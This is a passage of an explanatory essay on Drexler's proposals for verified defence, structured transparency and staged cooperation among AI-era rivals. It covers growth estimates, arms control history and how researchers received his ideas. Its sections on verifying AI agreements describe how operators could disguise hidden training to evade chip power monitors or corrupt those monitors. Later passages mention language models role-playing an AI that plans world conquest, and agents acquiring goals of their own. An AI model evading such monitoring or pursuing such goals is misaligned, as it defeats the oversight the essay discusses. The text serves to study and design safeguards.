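Robots have multiplied much more slowly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reports that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, a pace at which a thousandfold increase would take 60 years. Forethought expects AI to accelerate first because developers can copy a program immediately, while manufacturers would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

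Software research could also speed itself up before factories do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that, after full automation, about 8.5 doublings of software quality would make progress ten times as fast. At an initial rate of one doubling a year, this would take a little over three years.

Forethought thinks physical output could rise about tenfold before robots replaced manual workers. AI would tell people how to do their jobs better, improve the organisation of factories, and free office workers for manual labour. If this happened quickly, it could provide much of the early gain that Drexler's argument depends on. But the estimate is the product of several rough guesses and assumes people would accept the new jobs.

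Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He used American data on what 402 industries buy from one another and treated robots and chips as additional products. He estimated that output could double about once a year without new technology, because the economy could reinvest in machines without needing people to operate them.

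The first doubling would take several years because today's economy makes few of the robots and machine tools required. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the meantime, investors would compete for machinery and builders, and physical goods would become more expensive, so a leader who had promised abundance might first have to explain shortages.

Energy could also limit later growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* explains that an economy that runs on solar panels can't double faster than a panel can produce the energy used to build it. Panels that produced that much energy in ten days would allow extremely fast growth, but engineers would first have to design and build them.

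Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, so it would take about 17 years to grow a thousandfold. He expects competing countries to reinvest most of what they produce, so their factories would mostly make more factories. This would delay the higher living standards that could reduce the rivalry between them.

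Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks sooner. Growth requires machines to take over nearly every task, while an attacker with superhuman programming skills might do great harm by breaking one link, such as the financial system.

### The order in which Drexler expects new capabilities

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler accepts that nobody can predict when particular advances will come. But he thinks their order is fairly predictable, because some depend on others:

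1. Provably secure software comes first, since AI is already improving quickly at programming and proving theorems.
2. Structured transparency follows, because inspectors need software they can trust.
3. Very large productive capacity takes longer, because factories are harder to develop than software or sensors.
4. Rapid deployment of new systems at scale has to wait for that capacity.
5. Massed, verified defence comes last because it depends on all the others.

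The security Drexler relies on therefore arrives last. Rivals would go through a period when they could build new weapons in huge numbers but not yet defend against them. By his own reasoning, mass-produced weapons could come one step before verified defence, because they need factories but no inspections. Fast progress could shorten this period, but Drexler does not expect it to change the order.

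It helps that rivals could learn to inspect each other's laboratories and data centres before either had enormous factories. Even imperfect detection can make cheating unattractive. But they would have to agree to let inspectors in before either could defend itself well.

### The late pivot

In the December 2024 essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes that governments prepare for a late pivot to verified defence, and describes four stages by which it might happen. He doesn't ask them to stop competing now, which he considers unrealistic.

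In the first stage, researchers study AI-enabled defences, and experts from rival countries discuss them unofficially. AI systems help turn these discussions into detailed plans, and some officials begin to take the plans seriously. In the second stage, growing uncertainty convinces governments that they can't rely on winning. They already have the plans, so official negotiations can start quickly.

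In the third stage, the rivals start inspections and use their expanded industry to replace offensive forces with defensive ones. Each verified step makes the next one safer. In the last stage, the great powers remain independent and still disagree, but their disputes no longer threaten anyone's survival.

Drexler thinks changes in military forces could take years rather than decades, and perhaps only months. Preparing for them would take little effort by comparison, and would be useful even if he is wrong about the timing. It is much less certain that governments would abandon a familiar strategy. He expects urgency to overcome bureaucratic resistance, but urgency can also lead to worse decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if history had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted only 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the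 negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

### Whether an arms race would prepare the way for defence

Drexler suggests that an early phase of offensive competition could lay the foundation for defence. A factory that makes attack drones could switch to interceptors, and a government that had already automated its arms industry could do so quickly. Binder's analysis gives this some support, because most of the growth he describes comes from general industries such as construction, machining and assembly.

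But the same growth could give the leader an advantage worth using. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Even if the lead in time stays constant, it becomes more dangerous as growth speeds up. If two countries follow the same path six months apart, the leader has 19% more output when output doubles every two years, and four times as much when it doubles every three months. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles.

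Followers might catch up by copying. A reader replying to Forethought doubts that copying would keep pace, because people leak secrets and learn from foreigners at ordinary human speed. If the leader's research ran a hundred times faster, a secret that took a year to leak would be a century out of date. Followers with advanced AI might learn faster than this, but past cases of catching up may still be a poor guide. A lead can also become very large before others close it. According to Forethought, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

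A late pivot is safest after massed defence becomes feasible but before any government becomes confident that it could win. If the leading government becomes confident first, it has less reason to accept defence for everyone, and its rival has a reason to strike before falling further behind. Drexler expects uncertainty to last long enough, but the order in which he expects capabilities to arrive doesn't establish this, because defence comes after productive capacity, where a lead could grow fastest.

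Starting the pivot earlier would reduce this danger but would require more trust. Rivals could agree early that each will build defences as soon as its factories can produce them, and begin inspections at once. A state that broke the agreement would have a smaller lead to exploit. Waiting until both sides had large arsenals would give them better defensive technology, but also more to give up.

### Whether the prospect of abundance is enough

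The prospect of growth can provide much of the deterrent to a bid for dominance before the growth arrives, even when it is far from certain, if a leader expects it soon enough to matter and believes the rival's promise to share. In the same example as before, a leader certain of thousandfold growth would need a 94% chance of victory to justify a bid. If the leader sees a 50% chance of that growth and a 50% chance of none, the threshold is 91%. If the leader thinks the growth has only a 14% chance, the threshold is 85%.

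Expecting explosive growth can also encourage racing. If a government expects the economy to double every year, it has an enormous total to share, but it may also fear that a rival's lead could soon become overwhelming. With 2.5% growth, it would have little reason to make sacrifices for a share of AI's gains, but also little reason to think a six-month lead would decide anything. Forecasts of explosive growth would help Drexler's case most if they came with a credible way to guarantee each side's share.

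### Sharing the gains in advance

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI research accelerates. One way to do this is to exchange ownership early. If two rivals each own 10% of the other's AI companies, and one side's companies end up with 90% of all profits, the losing side would receive 18% of the total instead of 10%. Each side would therefore have some interest in the other's success.

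Governments already buy such stakes in friendly countries. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX, for example, has invested in OpenAI. But investment between the main rivals has become harder, because the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. Foreign shares are also safe only as long as the host government protects the owner's rights. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Chips and data centres on a country's own territory would be harder to take away than shares, but they would also help that country compete.

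Companies could instead make windfall commitments, promising to give away part of any extraordinary future profits. Such a promise costs little today because the profits may never come. OpenAI made one in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything above that for its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, leaving the non-profit with a stake of about a quarter. The non-profit would still benefit from a windfall, but the change shows that a company can revise its promise as large profits become more likely. A commitment between rival states would need protection against the same kind of revision.

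Staged agreements limit how much rivals have to trust each other. If they divide a bargain into 100 equal exchanges, one that cheats can take about 1% of the gains before the other stops. The 2025 trade war truce between China and the United States worked somewhat like this, since each suspended export rules that it could restore. Rivals would do better to fix their long-term shares at the start and release only the benefits in stages, so that they don't fight over shares again at every doubling.

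The stages could follow Drexler's order of capabilities. He recommends starting with technical cooperation on inspection methods, safety standards and defensive uses of AI, which would be useful even if the larger agreement failed. Rivals could then open data centres to inspectors, and commit factories to defence once the inspections had worked. Each side would then have evidence of the other's conduct before it gave up its own chance of winning.

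## Technical trials and arms control cases on verified defence

Drexler's fourth premise is that states can protect themselves without threatening one another. The security dilemma often makes this impossible, but it is much worse in some periods than in others. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis traced the difference to whether defence has the advantage over attack and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

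### Jervis's four situations

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous. States that want only safety buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours much |
| Weapons look different | A state can show peaceful aims by buying only defences, but they are expensive and aggression may still pay | Safest. States can defend themselves cheaply and notice when a neighbour prepares to attack |

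Defensive weapons can help an aggressor. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon is a fort, because it cannot cross a border. But the forts Hitler built on Germany's western frontier in the 1930s made it harder for France to interfere with his plans elsewhere. Anti-aircraft missiles also look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offence" and "defence". Protecting a country's cities from missiles counts as offensive because it weakens the rival's deterrent. In Jervis's scheme, submarine-launched missiles count as defensive because they can retaliate but are of little use against the other side's submarines.

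*Coercive Cooperation* applies this scheme to AI. Drexler expects AI to move states from the most dangerous situation to the safest. Inspections would show which forces are defensive, and automated industry would give defence the advantage by producing defences on an enormous scale. A footnote to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* rejects the usual search for "defense-dominant technologies" because that search assumes attackers and defenders deploy forces of similar size.

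Interceptors that are individually poor can make a good defence in large numbers. Suppose a country faces 1,000 missiles, and each of its interceptors has an independent 50% chance of stopping its target. With one interceptor per missile, about 500 missiles get through. With ten per missile, about one gets through. With 20 per missile, or 20,000 in total, the chance that even one gets through is about one in a thousand.

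That advantage disappears if the attacker also builds 20,000 missiles, since half of them would get through. Drexler's defence therefore depends on an agreement to limit offensive weapons and on inspectors who can confirm that both sides comply. The calculation also assumes that interceptors fail independently, but a good decoy might fool all 20 at once.

### The defences Drexler sketched in 2019

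Section 32 of the 2019 report contains an early version of this idea, although the threat there is a hostile superintelligent agent rather than a rival state. Drexler proposes that AI services play attackers and defenders in simulated contests. The simulations would use generous estimates of what the attackers' weapons can do, but give the defenders far more resources. Security services would then deploy the defences that held, with ample margins, before any dangerous agent existed.

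After that, surveillance would set an upper limit on the physical capabilities an untrusted party could have, and the security services would keep enough force ready to counter those capabilities. Drexler thinks crude security measures might require strict limits on everyone's resources, while well-designed ones could be milder. Nobody would have to give AI systems good values first, because the defences are meant to hold whatever goals a hostile system has.

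Drexler assumes in this sketch that nobody opposes the preparations. This is reasonable if the enemy is an agent that nobody has built yet, but much less reasonable if it is a government that can see the defences being built. He also calls the security services impartial without explaining who would run them. One organisation with enough force to stop any attack anywhere would be a single controller. He admits that the section raises more questions than it can explore, including what legal and constitutional order would support such services.

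### How structured transparency controls information

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for sharing information under strict conditions. Drexler co-wrote the paper, which credits him with naming the framework. Sharing information is risky because anyone who receives a copy can use it for other purposes. Sharing one fact can also reveal others, as when someone shows a passport to prove their age and reveals their birthplace too. The owner may also have altered the information. A trusted overseer could handle these problems, but would then know more than anyone else, and somebody would have to watch the overseer.

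*Security without Dystopia*, Drexler's July 2024 essay, describes controls that designers can combine:

- Redaction removes details the recipient does not need, such as patients' names in a study of a disease.
- Query filters allow only agreed kinds of question.
- Rate limits allow only a certain number of questions, which makes mass surveillance impractical.
- Time windows open records for a set period or only after a delay.
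- Multi-party permission splits the key to the records, so that nobody can open them alone.

States have used simpler versions of these controls for decades. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, which NATO members, Russia and several other countries signed in 1992, the signatories flew over one another's territory to look for military preparations. Each had a yearly quota of flights and had to give 72 hours' notice. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

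AI could serve as a new kind of intermediary. *Defense-favoured coordination* suggests that groups could show sensitive information to a secure AI system without fear that the information would spread further. The two sides could delete the copy of the system they had used once it had answered, whereas a human inspector cannot forget a rival's secrets on request.

### One inspection from request to answer

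Suppose A and B have agreed not to train any AI model on more than 5,000 chips without telling each other. In May, B's analysts notice in satellite images that one of A's data centres gave off unusual heat in March. Sensors in the building have recorded its power use and network traffic, and the encrypted records stay in a sealed room on A's site. An inspection could then proceed as follows:

1. B submits a question: did more than 5,000 chips in this building train one model for over 48 hours in March?
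2. The query filter accepts it, because the question is of an agreed kind. It would have rejected a question about the model's purpose.
3. The system deducts one question from B's yearly allowance of 20.
4. It checks that the records are at least 30 days old. The delay prevents B from following A's current work.
5. A, B and a neutral country each hold part of the key, and any two parts open the records. The neutral country agrees to the request, so A cannot block it.
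6. An AI system that both sides have examined analyses the records inside the sealed room.
7. Redaction removes everything except "yes" or "no", which goes to B.

The allowance limits how much B can learn even if some of the questions are badly chosen. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most about a million possibilities, far too few to reconstruct an AI model made of billions of numbers.

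The system's answer is evidence and may be wrong. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has cheated, and the system catches 90% of violations but gives a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases. A "no" lowers B's estimate to about 1%, while a "yes" raises it only to 67%. Abandoning the agreement would be reckless when there is a one-in-three chance that A is innocent. In a domestic example, Drexler suggests that strong evidence should allow access to more information, as with a court subpoena. Here, a "yes" could entitle B to visit the building.

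B also has to trust the sensors. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* accepts that this seems to require already verified equipment, but holds that confidence can grow from an imperfect start. For example, A could supply ten sensors and let B choose five at random to take apart before installing the others. If A had tampered with three, there would be an 8% chance of B missing all of them, provided B could recognise tampering in the sensors it opened.

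### What trials have shown about verifying AI

The inspection above covers a building that A has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors must also establish that there are no large undeclared data centres. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so a violator would have to get past all of them.

| Layer | How it would work | Condition in 2025 |
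|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own work for confidential analysis | Some features common, but serious security problems unsolved |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Design and analysis problems unsolved |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices check whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems unsolved |
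| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to use, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedents exist, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Each state collects its own evidence | Precedents exist, but outsiders find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues considered only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but expected that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers had built and attacked many more prototypes.

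Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a physical sensor by attaching a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training from ordinary use of a model and from other computing with 97% accuracy. An external probe has an advantage because an operator could fake the chip's own readings. When they disguised training in several ways, an improved version of the program still caught nearly all of it, except for one disguise that often worked until they added another test. Every disguise also slowed the training by more than a quarter.

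An operator may disguise forbidden training in a way that inspectors have not anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore built a monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. In a trial on one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the monitor can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work. Inspectors would need to control those recordings. They could also test the monitor afterwards with training they had arranged themselves, although this does not expose every kind of corruption.

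Both results come from a single chip on a cooperative host's premises. If 10,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips, which might also make large training runs easier to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp say that their method needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

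Checking how a company uses a finished model is another unsolved problem. An inspector could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but the same model can give slightly different results on different runs, so the inspector has to decide how much difference to accept as normal. Even if the inspector confirms that the model is the declared one, showing that it is safe requires separate tests and an agreement on what they should measure.

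Finding hidden sites depends more on tracking AI chips and on ordinary intelligence gathering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, given strong political will and some participation by the inspected countries. It also warns that training spread over many places and better algorithms could make violations harder to find.

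### What inspectors could and could not examine in past agreements

In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The plan's authors thought inspectors could not keep track of dangerous plants in national hands, so an international authority would own or manage them, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations.

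Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, days before a United Nations commission approved the American plan with the Soviet Union abstaining. The plan then failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, though American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. The plan's failure is a warning about Drexler's late pivot, because the two sides disagreed mainly about who should give up an advantage first.

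The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was much more successful. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch. American inspectors also monitored the gate of a Soviet factory in Votkinsk, which made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like part of a banned one. They could measure vehicles leaving the factory and X-ray part of a missile inside its container. These checks could identify the banned type without revealing the whole design of the permitted one, as structured transparency requires.

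Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001 and had covered only declared sites. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after five years of accusations had failed to change Russia's conduct.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989.

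| Case | What inspectors could examine | What went unseen | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing, because the plan failed | The progress of the Soviet bomb | Air samples after the 1949 test |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | Declared bases and factories, and the destruction of missiles | Activity at undeclared sites | National intelligence, for the missile dispute after inspections ended |
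| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing, because it had no inspections | A very large weapons programme | Defectors and later Russian admissions |

For arms control, AI resembles both missiles and biology. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much power and cooling, and inspectors can stand at its gate. But chips, like laboratory equipment, can be used to develop either medicines or weapons. Besides access to buildings, inspectors would therefore need tools like Kimpson's to learn how operators used the chips. Pasechnik's defection also supports Baker and colleagues' view that verification should include whistleblowers as well as technology.

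### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Even perfect inspections would not make a country safe if nobody could stop an attack. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe used simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to study what happens when both sides invest more. Extra investment favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. For example, a few soldiers cannot cover a long border, so larger armies at first help an invader break through a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth helps the defender.

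War on the Rocks explains the same effect in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have an independent chance *p* of finding any one of them. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker can exploit an average of 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
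| 99.9% | 0.1 |

This supports Drexler's view that defence can win through scale, but it also suggests that AI could make attacks easier first. Whether defence recovers depends on defenders keeping up and repairing the flaws they find. If an attacker can find 99% of the flaws in a hospital's old equipment and the hospital can repair only 10%, the attacker can still use at least 89% of the flaws.

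Drexler also hopes to prevent software flaws instead of finding them. His 2019 report cites seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof that its code does what its designers specified. AI could make such proofs much easier to produce. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, and it would not stop an employee from giving away a password.

### Warning defenders first about weaknesses in cryptography

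In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses their AI systems had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, but did not publish the details. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

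The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that US officials had urged a faster move to newer encryption, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The New York Times, the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the joint statement did not announce a pause.

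Anthropic did publish other results, on the lattice cryptography that many organisations are adopting to protect against future quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers found that these results did not break the new US standards, and advised organisations to keep switching to those standards. Outside experts could check the published results, but not the secret ones.

The early warning gave defenders time to replace vulnerable systems, which can take years. But it went to one government, and the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Other countries have to trust the agency not to exploit a weakness before they can fix it. A similar warning under a treaty would have to reach every signatory at about the same time, and even advice to replace a particular system would give attackers a clue. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against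 slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

### Biology, drones and missiles

A pathogen spreads by itself, so a biological attacker does not need large factories, and a defender gains less from inspecting them. Drexler answers that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." His example is a system that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and intervenes before anyone makes a pandemic organism. The argument depends mostly on the resources being "properly positioned", since one unmonitored synthesis machine might be enough for an attacker.

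Screening can also fall behind the technology. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed many of them. The team had privately warned the suppliers beforehand, and the suppliers' improved software caught most of the redesigned toxins but not all.

Some biological defences can work without being nearly perfect. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once protection prevents more than two-thirds of those infections. Mass-produced masks and air filters could help achieve this, and air filters cannot be used as weapons. Laboratories are harder to inspect because vaccine research and weapons research can look alike.

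Drones show how quickly mass production can change the balance between attack and defence. Ukraine at first used missiles that cost millions of dollars to shoot down some Russian drones that cost tens of thousands. It then began building interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. This fits Drexler's emphasis on scale, but a small interceptor can also carry explosives to a target on the ground. Drexler imagines "precisely constrained weapon systems", which could mean interceptors with a short range or hardware locks that prevent attacks on ground targets. Limits in software alone would be easy to remove.

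Missile defence leaves the least room for error, because a defence that stops 99% of 1,000 nuclear warheads still lets ten through. A partial missile defence can also do more to encourage an attack than any other partial defence.

### When a shield covers a first strike

Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and A could destroy 95% of B's in a surprise attack. B would have 50 left to retaliate with. A shield that can stop 100 warheads would give A little protection against a full attack by B but could block B's entire retaliation, so it is useful mainly to a country that strikes first.

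In general, if a fraction *f* of *N* warheads would survive a surprise attack, a shield that can stop *S* warheads is most dangerous when *S* is between *fN* and *N*. In this example, that range is 50 to 1,000. If B puts its warheads on submarines and 80% would survive, the range shrinks to 800 to 1,000. Rivals would therefore be safer if they made their retaliatory forces hard to destroy before building large shields, and kept those forces until the shields could stop a full attack.

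Drexler replies that both sides would build defences together, under inspection, while reducing their offensive weapons. B's shield would then help protect its missiles from a surprise attack. He also notes that uncertainty can be stabilising, and that structured transparency can deliberately leave some things hidden. The location of missile submarines is an obvious candidate.

Rivals could still be worse off midway through the transition than at the start. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. They are worst off in between, because deterrence requires expensive forces and any war is large. This is a reason for rivals to deploy defences quickly once they have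 begun, although inspectors would then have less time to check each step.

### Whether states could turn the defences to attack

The factories that Drexler expects to switch from attack drones to interceptors could switch back just as fast. A country would therefore need enough defences in stock to stop any attack a rival could prepare before others responded. If a rival could secretly build 1,000 missiles a month for three months, and each missile required 20 interceptors, the country would need 60,000 interceptors in reserve. Better inspections would shorten the period of secret production and so reduce the reserve needed.

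*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* objects more broadly that technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence, and that peace comes more from statecraft than from innovation. It uses missile defence as its example, but accepts that some defensive work on AI and biotechnology is promising. Drexler partly agrees, since the defensive advantage he describes comes from defensive forces outnumbering attack forces, not from the nature of the weapons. But that advantage depends on rivals agreeing to limit their attack forces, and technology can make such an agreement more useful without making it easier to reach.

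### Whether monitoring would serve repression

A system that can find secret weapons programmes could also be used to find dissidents. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler admits that monitoring gene synthesis everywhere "immediately suggests dystopian prospects". He replies only that such dangers have many sources, and that any realistic way to govern surveillance and power will need advanced AI. *Security without Dystopia* gives a fuller answer. Investigators would be limited to narrow questions about particular cases, and overseers could withdraw access if anyone abused it.

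Baker and colleagues share the concern that verification could concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting it to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. The size limit would protect most people, because nobody trains a large AI model on a home computer, but it would not work for biological threats, which may need only a small laboratory.

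These safeguards are stronger between states than within them. In the example inspection, rivals A and B each hold part of the key, so each has a reason to resist misuse by the other. A government that monitors its own citizens may control the courts, the auditors and every part of the key. Citizens would need independent institutions to hold some of those parts, and such institutions are rarest in the countries most likely to abuse surveillance.

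### Mazarr's alternative of restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr proposes a strategy that relies less on new weapons and inspections. He expects AI to advance in many uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country the chance to dominate the rest. He sees a more pressing danger in a growing series of separate harms, such as terrorist attacks using AI-designed pathogens or accidents with systems that people cannot control.

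Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about AI, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes protecting power grids, improving cybersecurity and preparing to operate during disruptions. Each country would also keep the ability to retaliate, so that an attacker should expect a response. Mazarr calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

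A government could begin most of this work immediately, without a rival's permission. It could also protect itself against accidents and terrorists that no treaty between great powers would stop. But the strategy leaves each side vulnerable to the other's weapons, so it relies on the kind of deterrence that Drexler considers fragile. It also depends on gradual progress, and Mazarr concedes that governments might behave differently if a single breakthrough seemed about to decide the contest.

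The two proposals could partly complement each other, since stronger power grids and better cybersecurity would also help a country through the transition to verified defence. But they conflict over secrecy. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of a country's AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, while Baker and colleagues' inspectors need to know that no large data centres are hidden. A country could disperse and fortify its data centres but declare all of them, though this would give a complete list to a rival's military as well as its inspectors.

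## How researchers and commentators received the proposal

Most of the published reactions to Drexler's proposal come from a small, self-selected group of AI safety researchers and bloggers, writing mainly on forums such as LessWrong. Several knew Drexler or one another, and Ngo thanked both Drexler and Shah for their help with his comments. Any agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Many of them understand how developers train AI systems, so their views on AI services deserve some weight, but they have less authority on whether governments would accept inspections or share wealth.

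### The first readers in 2019

Shah published his summary of Drexler's report on LessWrong in January 2019, and readers left 77 comments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, called the report one of the most interesting things written about AI alignment in the past year, although he disagreed with large parts of it. Shah later admitted that he had read the report three or four times because he found it so hard to understand.

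Shah accepted that services would come before a unified agent, but expected a single system to overtake them eventually. Drexler replied by email that agents seem simpler and more efficient only because people imagine them as a closed box and forget the machinery inside. The exchange helped Shah separate two questions. The first was whether the best systems would be made of parts that people can understand or would be a single opaque whole, and he still expected the opaque whole. The second was whether an opaque system would pursue long-term goals. Shah was closer to Drexler on this question, because he thought such systems might well stay specialised for bounded tasks, though he worried that training could give them goals of their own.

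Wei Dai had read a draft and was disappointed by the final version. Drexler had told him that his concerns about human weaknesses were "critically important", but the report covered them in only three short paragraphs. Dai feared that AI would change people's circumstances faster than their judgement could adapt. Shah suggested building services that warn people about disruptive technologies and point out their blind spots. Dai asked how anyone would train such a service with so few historical examples, and Shah had no detailed answer. The lack of one is a serious gap because the design relies on people to choose among plans.

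In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo judged the model more useful for suggesting research than for predicting the future. He agreed that a world of services would be less likely to end in catastrophe than a world of unified agents, but took this as a reason to keep studying agents. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. His argument assumes that people will eventually build such agents and that governments can't be relied on to prevent it.

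Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, reviewed the report in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) and defended Drexler in the discussion of Shah's summary. But he thought one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis was the assumption that fairly responsible organisations would have advanced services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI.

The report reached a wider audience in August, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) explained its main idea with a comparison in *Book Review*. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Alexander found the idea so sensible that it worried him not to have thought of it when he read Bostrom's book five years earlier.

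He still had three doubts:

- Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler's answer was that a system with such broad knowledge could still be a service.
- Developers might find it easier to produce general ability by training AI in simulated worlds. This resembles evolution and might give the AI drives like those of animals.
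- Intelligent minds choose what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek. A system that can't direct its own thinking in this way might fall behind one that can.

Alexander showed his review to several people, who told him that Bostrom was still right. Many of them cited Branwen's argument that tools turn into agents. Alexander ended without a firm view.

### Drexler's own review in 2023

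Four years later, Drexler compared the report with what language models had made possible. He thought its general account of how people develop and organise AI fitted the new systems well, though the technology was unlike anything he had expected.

He conceded that he had not foreseen one general technology providing so many different services. He had argued that unified agents would be more complicated to build than services, but accepted that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. He thought language models have no goals of their own but can play the part of an AI that has them, including one that plans to conquer the world.

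Other developments encouraged him. Language models had learned a great deal about what people approve of, so an AI system could check a plan against that knowledge before acting. They had also acquired broad knowledge from text, without having to act in a simulated world, which partly answers Alexander's second doubt. This is less reassuring now than in 2023, because developers have since used a lot of trial-and-error training to make models better at long tasks.

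Some readers thought Drexler had conceded too little. One pointed out that even if services met all the needs of the productive economy, a person who simply wants more money in the bank might still gain from an agent told to earn as much as possible with little supervision. Another, replying to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, argued that AI had been moving towards one huge system since 2019, and that predictions made in 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, looked better than Drexler's. Both critics have a point about the technology, but neither shows that a general model must have open-ended goals.

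Drexler left out sections 26 to 37, saying they were outside the article's focus or too speculative to summarise. The omitted sections include section 32, on defences against dangerous agents, so the review contained no answer to Dai's objection that there might be no time to prepare such defences.

### What davidad kept and changed

The most ambitious plan to build on these ideas came from David Dalrymple (known as davidad), a researcher who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler had proposed an early form of the agency architecture, called "open agency". *The Open Agency Model* explains that the model describes roles and the relationships between them, regardless of which systems fill the roles. The forum page *Open Agency Architecture* credits the approach to both men, among others.

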